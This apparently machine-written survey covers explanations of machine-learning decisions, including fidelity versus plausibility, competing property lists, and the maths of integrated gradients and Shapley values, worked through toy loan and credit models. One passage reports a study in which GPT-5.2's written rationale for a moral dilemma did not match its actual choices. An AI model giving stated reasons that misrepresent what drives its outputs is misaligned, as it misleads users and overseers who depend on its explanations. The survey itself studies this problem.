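# What Explanations of Machine-Learning Decisions Need Besides Fidelity

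## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and why fidelity is not enough

A learned model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is fitted to example data instead of written by a person. Banks use learned models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to flag suspicious scans. Chatbots are learned models too. The inputs are called features, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel, or a word. The output is usually a score or a probability. It becomes a decision when somebody attaches a consequence to it, for example by refusing every loan application that scores below a threshold.

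Nobody, including its designers, can read the rule of a neural network with millions of parameters the way a person can read the rule of a very small model. The field of explainable artificial intelligence developed in response to this difficulty. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers from the field and defined an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". Some explanations cover a whole model, but most of the methods they found explain one output at a time. Someone is usually waiting for that kind of explanation, such as a refused applicant, a radiologist with a patient, or an auditor with a complaint to settle. The person who receives it is called the explainee.

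### A loan model, and the forms an explanation can take

Real models are too large for anyone to check an explanation against them by hand. A toy lender's model is small enough:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 0.1 × age

Income is measured in tens of thousands, and the lender approves at a score of 10 or more. An applicant aged 30 earns 40,000 and has missed one payment. The score is 8 − 3 + 3 = 8, so the lender refuses the loan.

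Explanations of this refusal could take several forms. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output; for images, the numbers usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to differ, for instance that with an income of 50,000 the score would have been 10 and the lender would have approved. A rule gives conditions under which the decision is always the same, such as that the lender refuses everyone under 50 who earns 40,000 or less and has missed a payment. An explanation by example points to a similar case, such as an earlier applicant with nearly the same record whom the lender also refused. Concept explanations replace raw inputs with concepts people already use, such as the ragged edge of a tumour instead of several thousand pixels. Language models can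 also produce written reasoning, a text presented alongside the answer as the grounds for it. These forms overlap. Nauta and colleagues, for example, don't count counterfactuals as a separate type, arguing that a counterfactual differs in the question it addresses and can use any of the other formats.

An additive attribution also needs a reference input. It measures contributions against that reference, and they sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the reference (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who earns 50,000, has missed no payments, is 40 years old and scores 14.

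| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Reference | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 2 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Age | 0.1 | 30 | 40 | −1 |
| Score | | 8 | 14 | −6 |

Each attribution is the weight times the distance from the reference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that Shapley values, an attribution scheme from game theory, take the same form for a model like this one if the reference is the population average. Attributions depend heavily on the choice of reference. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person of average height and weight gets zero for both features when the reference is the average person. Similarly, comparing this applicant with a 30-year-old would give age an attribution of zero, although the model, the applicant and the refusal would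 be unchanged. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that anyone who reports attributions should also report the reference.

### Fidelity, and why no single test settles it

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the model. It is also called faithfulness, correctness or soundness. The attributions −2, −3 and −1 are faithful to the loan model, given the reference. An explanation that attributed the decision to the applicant's postcode would be unfaithful, because the formula doesn't use the postcode.

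A large model has no readable formula to compare an explanation against, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes three common tests. Below, s(x) is the strength of the model's support for its decision on input x, and R is the set of features that the explanation names.

- Comprehensiveness is s(x) − s(x without R). A large drop counts in the explanation's favour, because the decision depended on those features.
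- Sufficiency is s(x) − s(R alone). Here a small drop is good, because the named features carry the decision by themselves.
- Infidelity applies to attributions. The tester changes the input many times, uses the attributions to predict how far the output will move, and averages the squared error.

These tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, as in a credit example that Shanklin and colleagues use for a related purpose. A short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of the available credit) raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One explanation names utilisation and another names the delinquency. Removing utilisation lowers the log-odds by 4 and removing the delinquency lowers them by 3, so comprehensiveness favours the first explanation. Keeping only utilisation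 preserves none of the increase, while keeping only the delinquency preserves 3, so sufficiency favours the second.

The infidelity formula treats an attribution as a rate of change. On that reading, income's attribution of −2 in the loan model means that the score will rise by 2 if the applicant earns 10,000 less, when in fact it falls by 2. The weights 2, −3 and 0.1 would pass the test perfectly, while the attributions −2, −3 and −1 would fail it. Both lists are true of the model, but they answer different questions. Shanklin and colleagues explain the whole dispute in much the same way. People agree that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model, but a bare list of features or numbers leaves open which claim it makes. The right test then depends on what the explainee will take the explanation to mean.

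Written reasoning needs other tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same trouble there: the available proxies rest on different assumptions, so verdicts vary across tasks and models. One of the more useful proxies comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A second model sees a language model's answer to one question, say whether a patient has heart disease, and has to predict its answer about a slightly different patient. It predicts once without the written explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

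gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 language models from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about the models' behaviour, but left out most of what could have been learned. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer.

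### Plausibility

One of those misleading explanations concerned a moral dilemma in which a car must continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and wrote that it did so on the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve, so the stated principle, though plausible, is a poor guide to what the model does.

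Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping it strictly apart from fidelity. They invent a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output, but picks random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because a silly-looking explanation would warn them of an error. Yet every highlight would be false as an account of the model. So neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it is evidence of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but untrue explanation of it.

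A faithful explanation can also look wrong. If a model has learned nonsense from flawed data, its grounds for its outputs will be nonsensical, and a faithful explanation will show them. Nauta and colleagues point out that someone inspecting the explanation by eye cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat fidelity as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree. Users need to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for the model and the kind of input they are working with.

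### Faithful explanations that fail

The refused loan applicant could truthfully be told "You would have been approved at 50", because twenty more years add 2 points and bring the score to exactly 10. But this is useless to someone aged 30. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives changes of age as an example of a counterfactual that can match a model's decision boundary perfectly and still be of no practical help. Such an explanation lacks actionability, which means the explainee can't do anything useful with it. A statement about income would have been just as true and more helpful, so the mistake was choosing the wrong true statement for the applicant. The statement about age would be very useful to an auditor who wanted to know whether age can change a lending decision.

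The second case of Moshkovitz and colleagues comes from breast cancer screening. A heatmap correctly marks a lesion in a mammogram, but the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the heatmap contains nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. Moshkovitz and colleagues take the case from *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which explains why the location is so little help. The radiologist has to decide whether to order a biopsy, and that decision depends on attributes of the lesion such as the shape of its margin. Barnett and colleagues compare this to a picture of a vase. Highlighting the vase explains well why a model reports that the picture contains one, but not why a model classifies the pattern on the vase as Roman rather than Asian.

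The mammogram heatmap fails on completeness, which here means how much of the model's reasoning the explanation accounts for. It shows which region influenced the output but not what the network computed from it. Barnett and colleagues built a system that supplies some of what is missing. It matches areas of the lesion to typical examples from its training images, uses the matches to classify the margin (for instance as spiculated, with spikes radiating from the mass), and derives the risk of malignancy from the margin type. Heatmaps can still help engineers find models that rely on irrelevant cues, such as the type of imaging equipment, which accounted for the good test results of some earlier medical models.

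A less obvious failure occurs in credit refusals, where the stated reasons can omit a factor whose correction would help the applicant more. United States law requires lenders to give a refused applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing them that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It divides the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, shares joint effects between the factors that produce them, and lists the largest. In the example with four factors, credit history and utilisation get 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

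That notice accurately reports how the gap is divided, but it fails on situatedness, the fit of an explanation to the explainee's knowledge, question, task and circumstances. The applicant needs to know which entries to check or change, whereas the notice ranks factors by their share of the gap. Shanklin and colleagues, with good reason, stop short of saying that notices should rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. When either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so such a ranking would leave out both.

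People can also go wrong by treating a true account of the model as an account of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model computes from whether its outputs track what it is supposed to predict. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe how a faithful attribution can mislead people about the latter. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Many popular attribution methods will then give age a substantial score, which accurately reflects how the model uses age. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from that score that age is related to the disease.

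Haufe and colleagues similarly point out that a change can improve a loan applicant's score without making the applicant more likely to repay. More detail about the model would not solve either problem, because the missing information is about the data and the causes behind it. They conclude that fidelity is not enough for most of the purposes people have in mind, including finding faults in models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to intervene on.

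### Whether an explanation can do without fidelity

Moshkovitz and colleagues call fidelity typically necessary and rarely sufficient, but they allow that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need a true account of how the model produced it. They cite Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), who use the word "explanation" in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* for the supporting details in a chatbot's answer. These details explain why the answer is correct, and Kim and colleagues don't assume that the model reached it the same way. The exception is reasonable, because a reader can check the steps of a derivation regardless of what happened inside the model.

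Their experiment suggests that readers do less of this checking than the exception requires. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared chatbot answers, some correct and some incorrect. Supporting details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources and contradictions within the supporting details each reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) offers a broader defence of imperfect explanations, arguing that approximations can still help. It responds to critics who object that most methods only approximate a model's reasoning after the fact. One critic, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop the mammography system, has argued that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make that model redundant. The paper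 quotes the philosopher Páez on scientific models and idealisations, which aid understanding "despite being literally false representations of their objects". It also cites a study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the model's output. In another study it cites, explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its input.

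That last result is a weaker case for doing without fidelity than it seems, because an explanation that helps people predict a model's behaviour has passed much the same test that Mayne and colleagues use to measure fidelity. Hatherley and colleagues dispense only with a replica of the internal computation, and an explanation can lack that and still be true about which inputs lead to which outputs. The gain in accuracy on lung lesions is a better case, since a false explanation could in principle produce such a gain, as the punctuation example shows.

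Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a limit. They imagine a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money, when the real motive is fear for the manager's own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision. A borrower given a false reason for a refusal would likewise try to fix the wrong part of the application. American regulators don't allow false reasons for credit refusals anyway, since the official interpretation of the rules requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

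## The properties researchers have proposed

Cases like the loan notice and the mammogram heatmap reveal requirements one at a time, but several groups of researchers have tried to list them all. Each group worked mainly from other researchers' writing, so the lists are good evidence of what the field considers desirable but weaker evidence of what loan applicants or radiologists need.

### Four lists and how their makers built them

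Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, wanted every explanation method to come with a standard document describing its abilities and limits. They collected criteria that other authors had proposed or applied without naming them, and filled in a sample sheet for LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. The sheet covers technical scope, deployment, safety, validation and usability. Its eleven usability requirements concern the person receiving the explanation most directly.

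The first two properties are soundness, which means fidelity, and completeness, which here means that the explanation also holds for similar cases. Contextfullness means stating the conditions under which the explanation holds. An explanation should also be short (parsimony), no more complex than the explainee can handle (complexity), adapted to what the explainee knows (personalisation) and open to follow-up requests (interactiveness). It should suggest something the explainee can do (actionability) and emphasise recent causes over older ones (chronology). The last two, coherence and novelty, are in tension because an explanation should agree with the explainee's beliefs but also contain something surprising. Sokol and Flach think a system can balance the two only if it has some representation of what the explainee already believes.

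Nauta and colleagues started from papers that discuss in general terms what makes an explanation good. They merged different names for the same idea, tried to limit overlap between properties, and ended with twelve, the "Co-12", whose names all begin with "co".

| Group | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true of the model (fidelity) |
| | Completeness | It covers much of what the model does |
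| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It sets this outcome apart from others, answering "why not?" or "what if?" |
| | Covariate complexity | People can understand the features it uses and how they interact |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short and free of repetition |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation make it clear |
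| | Confidence | It gives accurate information about how certain the output or the explanation is |
| User | Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| | Coherence | It agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs (plausibility) |
| | Controllability | The user can interact with it or correct it |

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) considered only properties that had been defined by a formula. They went through five years of papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, followed the citations, and searched for the terms they had found. Nearly all the formulas fell into four families. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Fidelity has its usual meaning. Compactness is the mental effort an explanation demands, which the formulas approximate by the explanation's size. Homogeneity is whether a property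 such as fidelity holds equally across groups of people, for example whether explanations are as accurate for women as for men.

Subhash and colleagues write that exact definitions allowed them to unify the twelve properties of Nauta and colleagues into four. This simplifies the list but also changes what it covers. None of the four has an obvious place for the format of an explanation or for the user's control over it. Homogeneity, one of the four, has no counterpart among the twelve because Nauta and colleagues put fairness outside their scope.

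Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) give the most recent of the four lists in *Unifying VXAI* (VXAI stands for the evaluation of explainable AI). They gathered 362 publications that introduced functional metrics, which score explanations without human participants, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. To organise these groups, they compared earlier lists and chose seven desirable properties. Parsimony and plausibility concern the reader, and the other five are technical: fidelity, continuity, consistency, coverage (the method can explain every case) and efficiency (it runs fast and works on many kinds of model).

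Dembinsky and colleagues also invent two useless explanations to show why no single property is enough. A heatmap that highlights an entire image includes everything relevant, but it is not concise and is probably incorrect. A method that names the same concept for every input would be perfectly stable and very brief, but people would learn nothing from it about the individual case.

Side by side, the lists agree well on fidelity, brevity and stability, and much less on anything that depends on the explainee:

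| Requirement | Fact sheets | Co-12 | Four families | VXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Soundness | Correctness | Fidelity | Fidelity |
| Completeness | Completeness, contextfullness | Completeness | Within fidelity | Within fidelity |
| Brevity | Parsimony | Compactness | Compactness | Parsimony |
| Stability | Explanation invariance (under safety) | Consistency, continuity | Robustness | Consistency, continuity |
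| Plausibility | Coherence | Coherence | None | Plausibility |
| Situatedness | Personalisation, complexity, interactiveness, novelty | Context, controllability | None | None |
| Actionability | Actionability | Within context | None | Within plausibility |
| Temporal order | Chronology (recent causes only) | None | None | None |

### Words that mislead

The rows of such a table suggest more agreement than there is, and "completeness" is the worst case. The word has at least five meanings:

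- How much of the model's inner working the explanation describes. Nauta and colleagues call this reasoning-completeness. Printing the toy lender's formula would achieve it in full.
- How well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs, which they call output-completeness. A second model that always reproduced the lender's decisions would have it, even if it reached them by a different route.
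- How many other cases the explanation applies to, as in the fact sheets. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring the share of all cases that it covers.
- Whether the attributions add up to the whole difference between the output and the reference output, as the loan attributions do.
- Whether the named features carry the decision by themselves (sufficiency).

An explanation can be complete in one sense and very incomplete in another. The toy lender's rule about low earners under 50 with a missed payment guarantees a refusal, so it is complete in the last sense. But if only 3% of applicants meet its conditions, it scores poorly on the fact sheets' measure.

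Authors also disagree about how completeness relates to fidelity. Sokol and Flach treat completeness and soundness as the two measures of fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues also treat completeness as part of fidelity, reasoning that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits a key feature or includes an irrelevant one. Nauta and colleagues separate completeness ("the whole truth") from fidelity, which they call correctness ("nothing but the truth"). They add that completeness has to be balanced against both correctness and compactness.

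The case for keeping correctness and completeness apart is better, and some of it comes from Dembinsky and colleagues. They say that the two "cannot be meaningfully disentangled", yet their example of the fully highlighted image is complete and probably incorrect. They also describe a separate test for each, close to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. The correctness test removes the most important features first, and the completeness test removes the least important first. Researchers don't agree on these labels, though. Nauta and colleagues count deleting the named features and checking that the decision changes as a test of completeness.

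Terms for stability also vary between lists. In the fact sheets, a "stable" method gives the same explanation when run again on the same input, and a "consistent" one gives similar explanations for similar inputs. The Co-12 calls the first property "consistency" and the second "continuity". A reader who knows only one list will misread a claim that a method is consistent. Subhash and colleagues report that different papers call a single property robustness, stability or even fidelity.

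Researchers disagree about what stability should require, as well as what to call it. Sokol and Flach want explanations of the same case to be comparable across retrained models. Dembinsky and colleagues do not require this, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

"Context" is ambiguous too. In the Co-12 it refers to the user's needs, while "contextfullness" in the fact sheets refers to the limits within which an explanation holds. "Coverage" in VXAI concerns whether a method can explain every case, but elsewhere it often means the share of cases to which a single explanation applies.

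### What the lists leave out

Dembinsky and colleagues considered including the recipient's context but decided against it. They argue that plausibility mostly covers it, and that the rest depends too much on individual users for any computed score to serve as a proxy.

Neither reason is very convincing. Plausibility does not cover context, because an explanation such as "You would have been approved at 50" can match what many people expect of banks and still be useless to a 30-year-old. Nauta and colleagues had also already found some computed scores for context. One estimates how difficult it would be for a person to act on a counterfactual, and another uses artificial data to simulate how useful explanations are for a user's task. These are crude, but so is counting features to estimate how easy an explanation is to understand, which VXAI accepts as a measure of parsimony. VXAI does include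 metrics of actionability, but it counts them towards plausibility, even though an explanation can look entirely reasonable and still require something impossible.

Neither the Co-12 nor VXAI includes temporal order. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets include chronology, but only as a rule for choosing between equally good causes. In their example, an applicant with three current loans would qualify for a new one after repaying any one of them. All three loans explain the refusal equally well, but Sokol and Flach say that people find the most recent one the most natural reason to give. The rule doesn't cover the order in which a model used its inputs, or whether the same events in a different order would have led to a different decision.

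Temporal order is hard to fit under fidelity or completeness. A bare set of features makes no claim about order, so a test of whether its claims are true will not detect the omission. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) includes chronology in a vocabulary of several dozen desiderata but uses the term in two senses. The vocabulary defines it as a preference for recent causes, while a later example uses it for temporally consistent information that supports conclusions about cause and effect. The paper adds that chronology in the second sense requires causal structure, which current explanation methods largely lack.

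Only some of the lists include privacy and security. Sokol and Flach ask what an explanation reveals about the model and its training data, and warn that a counterfactual can disclose the exact threshold a model uses. Nauta and colleagues leave out both privacy and fairness.

### Whether a general list is possible

Nauta et al. and Dembinsky et al. want a standard set of properties because researchers often support a new method with a few attractive examples that readers can't compare with those in other papers. If everyone measured the same properties, users could compare methods, and developers could train models to score well.

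Subhash and colleagues argue that terms such as "fidelity" and "compactness" need fixed meanings, even if the right explanation depends on the situation. A patient who wants to lower a cardiac risk, or an applicant who wants a loan, needs a short list of features without false positives, since acting on a wrong one is wasted effort. A scientist studying protein interactions may prefer a longer list with some false positives, because an expert can weed those out but will never investigate an interaction that the list omits. Fixed meanings are needed to describe this difference, and with them developers could also check by computer which methods suit a given situation before paying for studies with people.

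Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, doubt that anyone can define a good explanation in general. They define it as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the person's internal picture of how something works. Because the fit depends on who the recipient is, what that person wants and the circumstances, they call finding a good explanation an "ill-defined" problem. A list of the 100 most important features may be less useful to a rejected applicant than learning that another $200 of income would have been enough. Regulators may want rigorous documentation that would overwhelm the same applicant.

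Their most telling example involves credit card fraud. A company explains why it flagged a transaction, for instance because the amount was a round number or because a purchase abroad followed too soon after one at home. Fraudsters read the explanations, avoid round amounts and space out their transactions. A refused borrower wants an explanation that shows how to get a different decision, but here such an explanation defeats the purpose of the system. This is a serious problem for any attempt to combine the properties into one score. Giving actionability less weight would not solve it, because here more actionability makes the explanation worse.

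A shared list can still be useful, since we need the concept of actionability to describe what went wrong in the example. Martens and colleagues offer their own general list of problems: explanations may be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. The first four correspond closely to correctness, context, consistency and coherence in the Co-12. Their cases are only illustrations, and they call for research into how common and how severe each problem is.

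Martens and colleagues' definition of a good explanation also has a weakness. If explanations were judged only by their fit with the recipient's mental model, a false explanation that confirmed what the recipient already believed would be favoured. Martens and colleagues recognise this danger and describe a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation doesn't conflict with the doctor's own views. But they can exclude such explanations only by requiring fidelity separately.

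*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* takes a middle position. It keeps a common vocabulary but rejects pursuing every property at once, which it calls "neither technically feasible nor conceptually possible". It says designers should first identify what a particular stakeholder wants to achieve, then work out which other properties that goal depends on. Any of these that existing techniques cannot deliver should become research tasks.

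The paper works through two cases. A person overseeing a system in operation has to catch errors in time, so explanations must be quick to produce and support intervention. An auditor deciding whether a system may enter the market has to learn enough about it to judge whether it meets the legal requirements, but doesn't need to intervene. In the oversight case, the paper finds that most of the properties rely on feature attributions, while actionability is easier to achieve with concept explanations. This makes the properties hard to satisfy together, but doesn't show that it is impossible. The paper also acknowledges that its maps of which property depends on which rest on its authors' judgement, and that other experts might draw them differently.

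Advocates of standard lists concede much of this. Nauta and colleagues recommend a profile of several scores, and say designers should decide how much of a model's reasoning to show based on the context. Dembinsky and colleagues consider an exact ranking of their seven desiderata implausible, because users in some settings can ignore some of them entirely. The defensible version of a general list is therefore a set of terms with fixed definitions, from which people choose the ones that suit their purpose.

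Fidelity is the most likely exception. Dembinsky and colleagues consider it foundational because an explanation that need not be true could be completely arbitrary. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* treats it as one of the properties that trust and accountability depend on.

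## Completeness as a sum that accounts for the whole output

Of the five meanings of "completeness", the requirement that attributions add up to the whole difference from the reference output is precise enough to check with a calculator. If x is the actual input, r the reference, and φ₁ to φₙ the attributions of the n features, this means

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(r)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe completeness as a check that a method is reasonably comprehensive in its accounting. They consider it especially desirable when people use a model's score as a number, for instance when an insurer estimates premiums from credit data. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call the same requirement "local accuracy". The two papers also introduced integrated gradients and SHAP, respectively,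 which both meet the requirement and are now very common.

The requirement rules out the most obvious method, which is to credit each feature with its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a single-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

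### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by measuring the gradient all the way from the reference to the input. Every feature moves from its reference value to its actual value along a straight line. The method averages the gradient for each feature along the way and multiplies it by the distance the feature moved:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at that point on the line.

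The attributions sum to f(x) − f(r) because together they account for every change in the output on the way from r to x. In each tiny step, the output changes by the sum, over all features, of the feature's gradient times the distance it moved. A feature's attribution is the total of its terms over all the steps. Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

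Their original proof had a gap. It assumed that gradients exist at almost every possible input, but they must exist at almost every point on this particular line. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes the gap and cites a counterexample by other researchers. The proof also fails, for example, when the model outputs the larger of two inputs and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The inputs are then equal at every point on the line, and the gradients don't exist where the inputs are equal.

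### Shapley values

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which reaches the same total by revealing the features one at a time. Each feature has its reference value before it is revealed and its actual value afterward, so the model's output starts at f(r) and ends at f(x). Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it is revealed, and the credits add up to f(x) − f(r).

A feature's credit can depend on which features came before it, however, and usually there is no reason to prefer one order. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. (Some variants for sequences average only over orders that respect time.) Since the credits have the same total in every order, the averages have that total too. As a formula,

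φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders altogether. Three features have only six orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and nobody can go through all their orders, so software approximates the average.

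Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given definition of the model's output when some features are hidden, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that a missing feature gets zero attribution. The second is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, no matter which other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

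Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, but they can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with actual input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated gradients attribute the whole rise in output, from 0 to 1, to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the actual input. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from their reference values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

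Integrated gradients were originally presented as the natural choice among methods that follow a path from reference to input. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They use other sets of axioms to identify the method uniquely, most of which include completeness alongside further requirements. Further requirements are needed because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how that sum is divided among the inputs.

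### Two models with the same attributions

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂. The actual input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0), so the attributions must add up to 1. On the straight line from the reference to the actual input, both inputs equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is also α and averages 0.5 along the line, so integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the inputs can be revealed. If x₁ is revealed first, the output stays at 0 and x₂ then gets all the credit. In the other order x₁ gets all of it, so the average is again 0.5 each.

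The model g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 averages the inputs. Its gradient with respect to each input is 0.5 everywhere, and revealing either input adds 0.5 regardless of order. Both methods therefore attribute 0.5 to each input, as they do for f.

But if x₁ drops to 0, f falls to 0 and g falls only to 0.5. Someone who reads the attribution as the amount the output would lose without x₁ will be right about g but wrong about f. The applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation would make the same mistake by reading each factor's share as the gain from correcting it.

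Using a different reference changes the attributions. The table gives those of x₁ and x₂ for the same actual input, (1, 1), and the two methods agree in every case.

| Reference | f = x₁ × x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Average over (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The last row resembles common practice with SHAP, where the starting point is the model's average output over a dataset. In the middle row, only x₁ differs between the reference and the input, so completeness assigns it the whole difference in output, which is the amount the output loses when x₁ drops to 0. A complete sum can therefore answer a what-if question, provided the reference is the changed input. But the attribution is then just the model's output on the original input minus its output on the changed one.

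For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the reference because it contains no objects. With that reference, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the model relies on its being black, just as the applicant's age does when the reference age is also 30. For text, they use a reference of all zeros, which does not correspond to any real text.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

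Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem with the product and the average is general. They consider a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. The user must choose between two possibilities, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attributions.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is defined as it is elsewhere in this section, with the reference output averaged if there are many reference inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients have both properties, given suitable gradients. So does the usual version of SHAP, which fills in hidden features without regard to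 the revealed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it, with hidden values that depend on the revealed ones, but did not prove it.

Later authors sometimes misreport the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), whose own theorem is about rankings that change when a model is retrained, states that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". The two properties can coexist, and the misreported theorem is about methods that have both.

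It rests on two assumptions:

- Some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. With a dataset as the reference, one example outside it is enough.
- The range of possible models must be rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with simple straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Linear models don't, and for them the theorem fails.

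The toy lender illustrates the proof. Its score is a sum of separate terms, so by completeness and linearity the attribution of income must be the income term at the applicant's 40,000 minus the income term at the reference of 50,000, or 8 − 10 = −2. The term's values between those incomes don't affect this number. A second lender's income term could also be 8 at 40,000 and 10 at 50,000, but fall to 7.6 at 42,000 before climbing again. Its attribution for income would also be −2, but a raise of 2,000 would add 0.4 to the applicant's score at the original lender and subtract 0.4 at the second. Changing the term only at 50,000 could produce any attribution without altering the effect of a small raise.

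More generally, for any local behaviour and any attribution there is a model that has both. In the worst case, therefore, a user cannot infer the local behaviour from the attribution any better than by guessing. A user who sees −2 and concludes with 70% probability that a raise would help is right 70% of the time about the original lender and 30% of the time about the second. The two figures always add up to 100%, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a weighted coin. In statistical terms, sensitivity plus specificity cannot exceed 1.

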